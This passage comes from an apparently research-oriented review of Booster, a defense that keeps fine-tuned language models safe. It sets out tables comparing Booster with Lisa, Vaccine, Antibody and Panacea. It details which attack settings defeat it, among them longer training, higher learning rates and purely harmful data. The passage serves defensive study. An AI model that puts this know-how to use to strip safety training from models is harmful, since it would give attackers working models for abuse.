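| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 78.6 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 90.5 | 89.4 | 90.8 |

On Qwen-3.5-4B, Booster was worse than no defense on all three tasks, even at the standard p = 0.1. It helped by about five points on the larger 9B Qwen model and made almost no difference on Llama. Booster's effect on accuracy also varied: on GSM8K at p = 0.1, Qwen-3.5-4B reached 45.0% with Booster and 66.5% with SFT, but at p = 0.5 the 9B model reached 59.7% with Booster and 30.0% with SFT.

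Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that methods such as Vaccine and Booster redistribute harm instead of controlling it when the harmful fraction is large. Their setup supports a narrower conclusion, because the alignment had largely failed. The SFT-aligned models gave harmful answers to 35% to 79% of the test questions before any attack. The corresponding figure for Gemma-2-9B was 1.5% in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

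The alignment data is a likely reason. Entesari and Fazlyab selected BeaverTails examples whose answers were labeled "safe", but a safe answer need not be a refusal. Training on these examples raised the harmful score of Qwen-3.5-9B from 43.4% to 54.6% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.3% to 78.6%. If the alignment dataset doesn't teach refusals, Booster has little refusal behavior to preserve.

Antibody's results in the same paper fit this explanation. Its alignment stage includes training on explicit refusals, and it brought the scores before the attack down to 20.4% on Qwen-3.5-4B, 22.4% on Qwen-3.5-9B and 42.6% on Llama-3.1-8B.

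Some of the gap between SFT and Booster may not be due to the penalty, because Entesari and Fazlyab aligned the SFT models for 3 epochs and the Booster models for 20. They point out that Antibody's greater safety before the attack cannot be credited to its objective alone because of the same difference. The same is true of Booster. They also merged every alignment adapter into the model and trained a new one during the attack, so the attack trained weights that Booster's penalty had not covered.

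Entesari and Fazlyab also scored answers strictly, counting one as harmful if the moderation model gave any category of harm a probability above 0.4. This affects all methods alike, but it makes the percentages hard to compare with those in other papers.

The results still show a provider what can happen when someone applies Booster's published settings to a new model and alignment dataset, but not whether the penalty would work on the same models after effective safety training. To find out, one could align Qwen-3.5-4B on explicit refusals for 20 epochs with each method and report the harmful scores before and after the attack. Li and colleagues, who tested a range of fine-tuning attacks and defenses under common conditions, also found that a defense's effectiveness depends on the model's architecture and its state of alignment.

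### Model size and alignment method

The favorable results all come from models of seven to nine billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024. Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison goes outside those release years and includes a smaller model, but no larger ones. Commercial services often fine-tune much larger models.

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning for alignment. Entesari and Fazlyab started from models already tuned to follow instructions, but they applied Booster only in a further round of supervised training. Huang and colleagues note that the losses would be more complicated with reinforcement-learning methods, and Nguyen and colleagues leave direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning to future work.

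A provider could keep Booster's penalty on harmful answers and replace only the alignment loss f(w) with another training method's objective. The new objective would produce gradients of a different size, which would change the balance between the two parts of the update. The default λ of 5 might then be too weak to help, or strong enough to stop the model from learning to refuse, so the provider would have to tune λ again.

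## Results with more attack steps, higher learning rates and more harmful data

Booster slows an attack without stopping it, so its results depend on how strong the attack is. The default attack uses 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and runs for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. Huang and colleagues also tried larger datasets and larger harmful fractions. Later papers tested more epochs, higher learning rates and datasets with no legitimate examples.

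### Larger datasets and larger harmful fractions

Huang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with SST-2 datasets of five sizes, each with 10% harmful data. They trained for 20 epochs on each, so larger datasets meant more training steps.

| User examples, n | Training steps | SFT | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.60 | 13.30 | 4.50 | 3.80 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.70 | 32.10 | 28.30 | 8.30 |
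| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.90 | 58.20 | 53.60 | 20.10 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.00 | 68.60 | 66.70 | 33.60 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.30 | 73.10 | 73.80 | 50.90 |

Booster had the lowest harmful score at every dataset size, but at 2,500 examples the model still gave unsafe answers to about half of the harmful requests. Booster's score at 2,000 examples, 33.60, almost equals the SFT baseline's score at 1,000. Interpolating between the SFT results gives a similar two-to-one ratio for Booster's scores at 1,500 and 2,500 examples. In this test, an attacker needed roughly twice as much data and training to reach the same harmful score with Booster as with SFT.

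Raising the fraction of harmful data also weakened the defense. The next table combines the original results on SST-2 and GSM8K with the GSM8K results that Nguyen and colleagues obtained on separate datasets. Every attack used 1,000 examples.

| Harmful fraction, p | SST-2: SFT | SST-2: Booster | GSM8K: SFT | GSM8K: Booster | GSM8K re-test: SFT | GSM8K re-test: Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
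| 0.05 | 21.90 | 4.80 | 14.80 | 7.70 | 10.68 | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | 33.70 | 8.30 | 23.20 | 9.50 | 15.59 | 2.91 |
| 0.15 | 49.30 | 14.20 | 32.40 | 11.40 | 19.06 | 5.10 |
| 0.2 | 61.70 | 25.50 | 40.00 | 17.30 | 23.94 | 9.06 |
| 0.25 | – | – | – | – | 27.85 | 13.49 |

In the re-test, Booster's harmful score was 84% lower than SFT's at a harmful fraction of p = 0.05, but only 52% lower at p = 0.25. On SST-2, the reduction shrank from 78% at p = 0.05 to 59% at p = 0.2. In the original GSM8K experiments, however, the reduction stayed between about 48% and 65% and was smallest at the lowest harmful fraction.

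Across the two SST-2 experiments, adding movie reviews while keeping the number of harmful examples fixed doubled the number of training steps, and the longer attack did more damage. A dataset of 1,000 examples with p = 0.2 contains 200 harmful ones, as does a dataset of 2,000 with p = 0.1, and the model trains on each harmful example 20 times in both cases. Booster's harmful score was 25.50 with the smaller dataset and 33.60 with the larger one, and SFT's was 61.70 and 74.00. With 150 harmful examples, Booster's score was 14.20 with the smaller dataset and 20.10 with the larger one.

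Harmful scores rose with dataset size on GSM8K too. As the dataset grew from 500 to 2,000 examples, Booster's score rose from 3.60 to 38.50 and SFT's from 10.60 to 58.60. Vaccine did about as well as Booster, with its score rising from 1.20 to 36.90. Nguyen and colleagues found an even steeper rise with 20% harmful data, as described earlier in the discussion of their refusal loss.

A provider could limit the damage by capping the size of uploads, but this would lower accuracy for honest customers on harder tasks. Booster's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 13.70% with 500 examples to 21.30% with 2,000. On SST-2, where a small dataset is enough to learn the task, accuracy rose only from 92.66% to 94.61% over the full range of sizes.

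Booster did worse than SFT on Qwen-3.5-4B, and more harmful data also widened the gap. Entesari and Fazlyab found harmful scores on SST-2 of 46.4 for Booster and 42.5 for SFT at p = 0.05, and 60.0 and 51.6 at p = 0.25. At p = 0.5 the gap reached about 12 points. Safety training had largely failed on these models, so the results are little help in judging how quickly Booster's protection wears off when it works at first.

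### More epochs and higher learning rates

Adding epochs tests the effect of longer training more directly than enlarging the dataset, because it repeats the same examples instead of adding new harmful ones. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of epochs from 10 to 100 in their default attack on GSM8K, which uses 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful. With their batch size of 16, that is roughly 600 to 6,300 steps. Booster's harmful score increased significantly over this range, while the score for Antibody, their own defense, stayed below 10. An attacker can therefore weaken Booster's protection without collecting more harmful data.

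Booster's score also rose rapidly when Nguyen and colleagues raised the learning rate. Antibody's score began to rise significantly only at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the default. Nguyen and colleagues list large learning rates among Antibody's limitations. Antibody also acts during fine-tuning, so this comparison does not show that its alignment stage alone is more durable than Booster's.

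*Panacea* (2025), co-written by Booster's first author, tested Booster at a learning rate of 0.00002, twice that of the original experiments. On GSM8K with 10% harmful data, Booster had a harmful score of 42.3, compared with 45.8 for SFT. The corresponding scores in the original experiments were 9.5 and 23.2. Doubling the learning rate seems to have removed most of Booster's advantage, although other differences between the two papers' setups may have contributed.

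Doubling the number of attack steps had a similar effect on Booster. In the original experiments, using 2,000 GSM8K examples instead of 1,000 at the default learning rate raised Booster's score to 38.5, close to the 42.3 in *Panacea*. Doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps doubles the maximum distance the attack can move each weight.

*Panacea* also claims more broadly that models with alignment-stage defenses still learn harmful behavior after a few fine-tuning steps. Its evidence is a step-by-step comparison of SFT, Vaccine and RepNoise, which does not include Booster. The claim is too strong for Booster at the default learning rate, because Booster's harmful score changed little over 2,000 steps of the standard SST-2 attack. The result at the doubled learning rate suggests that this resistance does not hold far above the default rate.

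### How far an attack moves the weights

By the earlier estimate, Booster's simulated step is about as long as two or three steps of the default attack. That estimate assumed two corrected matrices per layer, but Entesari and Fazlyab, who used the same rank of 32, corrected three: the query, key and value matrices, which the attention mechanism uses to decide how tokens influence one another. If the original experiments did the same on Llama-2-7B, the number of trainable weights is

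$$32 \text{ layers} \times 3 \text{ matrices} \times 262{,}144 \approx 25.2 \text{ million}$$

If AdamW moves all d weights by the learning rate η, which is about the most it usually does, the length of the step is

$$\eta\sqrt{d} = 0.00001 \times \sqrt{25{,}200{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

The simulated step, with α = 0.1, still covers about two such steps, so the number of matrices hardly matters. At a learning rate of 0.00002, it covers one step. At 0.0001, a single step can have length 0.5, five times the length of the simulated step.

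Real steps are often shorter than the maximum, because gradients from different batches partly cancel in AdamW's running average. If the gradients were pure noise, the usual averaging settings would make a typical step a little under a quarter of the maximum. The simulation would then cover about nine steps, still less than half a percent of the attack.

After 2,000 steps of length 0.05, the final weights would be a distance of 100 from the initial weights if every step pointed the same way. If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, most of the movement would cancel and the distance would be about √2,000 × 0.05 ≈ 2.2, which is still 22 times α.

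Booster's penalty therefore doesn't directly constrain the weights where most of an attack happens. Booster still cut the harmful score by three quarters after 2,000 steps on SST-2, so the resistance must extend well beyond the simulated step. The alignment stage may help extend it, because Booster applies the penalty at thousands of points as the weights change, which could make a wider region resistant. But the objective doesn't guarantee how wide that region is, and the results for longer attacks suggest that a determined attacker can move the weights out of it.

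Booster with a large α did worse than no defense, so lengthening the simulated step is not a solution. Simulating many short steps, as TAR does, would cover more of the attack but require more compute during alignment.

### Why purely harmful data may be a harder test

AdamW can undo much of the effect of smaller harmful gradients, but less of it when the attacker mixes in benign data. To see how large the difference could be, suppose that Booster makes every harmful gradient ten times smaller without changing its direction, and that harmful and benign gradients would otherwise have the same length.

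In the default attack, 10% of the examples in an average batch are harmful. The harmful part of the batch's gradient has length 0.1 without Booster and 0.01 with it, while the benign part has length 0.9 in both cases. AdamW scales the update mainly by the larger, benign part, so the harmful part moves the weights about a tenth as far with Booster as without it.

When the fine-tuning data is purely harmful, the gradient has no benign part. If its size shrinks from 1 to 0.1, AdamW rescales the update to about its previous size, so the smaller gradient barely weakens the attack.

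The argument simplifies AdamW, which rescales each weight's update separately. If some weights respond to harmful data but barely to the user's task, AdamW will enlarge their updates even in a mixed attack. The harmful gradients can also make up more of each update later in training, because the benign gradients become small too once the model has learned to label movie reviews. This could help explain why longer attacks succeed.

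### Tests on purely harmful data

While testing CTRAP, their self-destruction defense, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on 100 to 500 harmful examples and no other data, using the default learning rate, 20 epochs and batches of 10.

| Harmful examples | Steps | Llama-2-7B: SFT | Llama-2-7B: Booster | Qwen2-7B: SFT | Qwen2-7B: Booster | Gemma-2-9B: SFT | Gemma-2-9B: Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
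| 100 | 200 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 400 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 17.0 | 3.4 | 22.6 | 16.4 |
| 300 | 600 | 36.4 | 17.7 | 21.7 | 7.4 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| 400 | 800 | 44.0 | 56.1 | 30.6 | 25.0 | 58.2 | 60.8 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 52.6 | 68.4 | 36.7 | 44.1 | 65.5 | 66.9 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed tables. The summary table swaps Booster's and RepNoise's averages for purely harmful data on all three models, but the paper's discussion of the Llama-2-7B results agrees with the detailed tables.

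Booster protected all three models against 100 harmful examples but none of them against 500. On Llama-2-7B, Booster's harmful score jumped from 17.7 to 56.1 when the attacker used 400 examples instead of 300, and it ended almost 16 points above the undefended model's. SFT's score rose steadily over the same range.

The same paper's mixed attacks on SST-2 used 500 examples in total and so also ran for 1,000 steps, which allows a comparison at equal length. With 25% harmful data, Booster scored 3.9 on Llama-2-7B and 3.3 on Qwen2-7B, against 30.2 and 21.8 for SFT. With purely harmful data, Booster's scores rose to 68.4 and 44.1. SFT's scores also rose, but less than doubled. On Gemma-2-9B, Booster's advantage in the mixed attack was smaller (19.4 against 28.4 for SFT), and it also disappeared when all the data was harmful.

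This roughly matches what the reasoning about AdamW predicts, except that Booster slowed a purely harmful attack over the first 400 steps. By then, the harmful score on Llama-2-7B was 4.1 with Booster and 25.0 with SFT. In the simplest form of that reasoning, Booster only makes harmful gradients uniformly smaller, so it should have barely slowed the attack, even at the start. Some of the protection must therefore come from something that rescaling cannot undo, such as a change in the direction of the harmful gradients or in how the loss behaves near the aligned weights.

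The comparison also changes both the number of harmful examples and the presence of benign data. The purely harmful dataset has 500 harmful examples and the mixed one has 125, so the extra variety could explain some of the difference. Training on 125 harmful examples alone for 80 epochs would match the mixed attack in number of harmful examples and steps. If Booster failed there too, the lack of benign data would be the likely cause.

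The rescaling argument does not explain why Booster eventually did worse than no defense. Booster's low harmful loss may become a disadvantage once refusals break down. If a Booster model assigns low probability only to the compliant opening of a harmful answer, as suggested earlier, an attack that restores the opening may need little further training to produce the rest. After ordinary safety training, the attacker has to restore both the opening and the rest of the answer. Recording the loss separately for opening and later tokens during a purely harmful attack would test this explanation.

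Yi and colleagues attribute the difference between the results on mixed and purely harmful data to the intensity of the attack. Whether or not they are right, a provider should not take a low score on the default mixture as evidence that Booster will resist an attacker who uses only harmful data.

### Adding Lisa during fine-tuning

The usual proposed remedy for these failures is for the provider to add a second defense during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues combined Booster with Lisa, which alternates between training on the alignment dataset and training on the user's data.

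In each phase, Lisa also penalizes the model for moving away from the weights it had when the phase began. If w₀ denotes those weights and u(w) is the loss on the user's data, the two phases minimize

$$f(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad u(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$$

The constant μ sets the strength of the second term, a proximal term that limits how much either phase undoes the other's training. Huang and colleagues set μ to 0.01 after trying four values.

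When used alone, Lisa was less sensitive than Booster to dataset size on GSM8K. Its harmful score stayed between 9 and 10 as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 2,000 examples, while Booster's quadrupled. On SST-2, however, Lisa's score rose from 10.60 to 51.50 as the dataset grew from 500 to 2,500 examples.

The combination did much better than either defense alone in the original GSM8K experiments on Llama-2-7B. The first two rows are averages over fractions of harmful data from 0.05 to 0.2, and the last two are averages over dataset sizes from 500 to 2,000.

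| Average over | Measure | Lisa | Booster | Booster and Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fractions | Harmful score | 10.38 | 11.48 | 1.88 |
| Harmful fractions | Fine-tuning accuracy | 12.00% | 18.05% | 13.83% |
| Dataset sizes | Harmful score | 8.33 | 17.43 | 1.88 |
| Dataset sizes | Fine-tuning accuracy | 12.73% | 18.03% | 13.70% |

The combination still resisted the attack at 2,000 examples, where it scored 2.00 and Booster alone scored 38.50. Its accuracy was about four points lower than that of Booster alone, a drop equal to nearly a quarter of the problems that Booster got right. On two other models, combining the defenses raised GSM8K accuracy on Gemma-2-9B from 58.40% to 61.10% and lowered it only slightly on Qwen2-7B, from 70.00% to 69.10%.

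Nguyen and colleagues repeated the combination in 2026 on separate datasets, with 20% harmful data and 1,000 user examples.

| Model | Task | SFT | Lisa | Booster | Booster and Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | SST-2 | 36.29 | 22.94 | 14.31 | 2.52 |
| Llama-2-7B | AGNEWS | 34.57 | 20.93 | 15.88 | 1.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 23.94 | 5.86 | 9.06 | 1.29 |
| Qwen2-7B | SST-2 | 33.86 | 18.46 | 3.96 | 2.15 |
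| Qwen2-7B | AGNEWS | 31.00 | 15.26 | 3.48 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 14.54 | 3.91 | 2.19 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SST-2 | 40.77 | 34.67 | 28.47 | 4.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AGNEWS | 39.91 | 33.33 | 19.22 | 2.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 32.05 | 13.02 | 22.13 | 1.15 |

The combination scored 4.10 or lower in all nine tests. Average accuracy on Llama-2-7B over the three tasks fell from 65.19% with Booster alone to 62.57% with the combination, while accuracy on the other two models changed by less than half a percentage point. On Gemma-2-9B with SST-2, the combination also beat Antibody, which scored 11.30 despite having its own defense during fine-tuning.

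The two defenses seem to reinforce each other. On Gemma-2-9B with SST-2, Booster alone left 70% of SFT's harmful score and Lisa alone left 85%. If their effects multiplied, the combination would leave about 59%, a score of around 24, but it scored 4.10. This is probably because Lisa has a limited number of steps to repair the damage from each stretch of training on the user's data. If a stretch does more damage than Lisa can repair, the damage builds up. Booster reduces the damage from each stretch, perhaps to an amount that Lisa can repair completely. Lisa also keeps the model closer to the aligned weights, where Booster works best.

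Neither paper reports how Booster and Lisa perform together on purely harmful data or at a higher learning rate, although these attacks defeated Booster alone. Huang and colleagues varied the dataset size only on GSM8K, where Lisa was already stable. An attack with 2,500 SST-2 examples would be a harder test, because each defense alone failed against it about half the time.

Lisa can also reduce the accuracy of newer models. In Entesari and Fazlyab's tests with 50% harmful data, it lowered Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 63.3% to 29.0%, although it raised the 9B model's accuracy from 30.0% to 51.7%. On the same task, Lisa reduced the 4B model's harmful score from 63.7 to 53.2, whereas Booster made that model worse. However, retraining on safe answers could not bring the score below what the weak initial alignment had achieved.

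### Repairing the model after fine-tuning

A provider can also change the weights after the user's training has finished. *Panacea* starts from the finding that adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights can make the model safe again, but also makes it worse at the user's task. *Panacea* instead computes a shift for each model and adds it to the weights.

The software looks for the shift, up to a fixed length ρ, that raises the harmful loss most. Treating the loss as a straight line near the current weights, as Vaccine and Booster do in their own calculations, gives the repaired weights

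$$w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}$$

This reverses Booster's simulated harmful step and makes the change permanent. Random noise has no particular direction, so it has to be large to disturb harmful behavior, and it disturbs the model's other behavior too. A computed shift can be smaller, which should reduce performance on the user's task less.

The provider does not have to guess the attack's learning rate or number of steps, because the attack is over by the time the software computes the shift. A high harmful loss also protects better at this stage than during alignment, since no further training follows to lower it. But raising the harmful loss does not by itself teach the model to refuse, so the provider would need to check that the repaired model refuses harmful requests rather than just answering them poorly.

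Combining the repair with Booster could be harder than combining Booster with Lisa. A short shift of length ρ raises the harmful loss by about ρ times the length of the harmful gradient, and Booster makes that gradient small. If the gradient is still small after the attack, the same shift will raise the harmful loss less. But if the attack has moved the model out of the flat region, the repair may work as well as on any other model. Measuring the harmful gradient of a Booster model after a successful attack would show which happens.

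### Whether alignment-stage defenses are still worthwhile

Huang and colleagues describe the rise in harmful score at larger fractions of harmful data as a common weakness of alignment-stage defenses, and they cite studies in which stronger attacks defeated TAR and RepNoise. They argue that research on these defenses is still necessary, even though a defender with so little control may face more sophisticated and less predictable attacks.

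Booster made a large difference when combined with Lisa, which gives this argument some support for companies that run their own fine-tuning service. Such a company can fix the learning rate, limit the number of epochs and add a defense during training, so Booster only has to slow the attack enough for these measures to work. This advantage is smaller if customers can choose the learning rate.

The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because an attacker who has downloaded the weights will not run Lisa or repair the model afterward. Doubling the training needed for an attack, as Booster did on SST-2, is a small obstacle, since it would lengthen the default attack from six minutes to about twelve.
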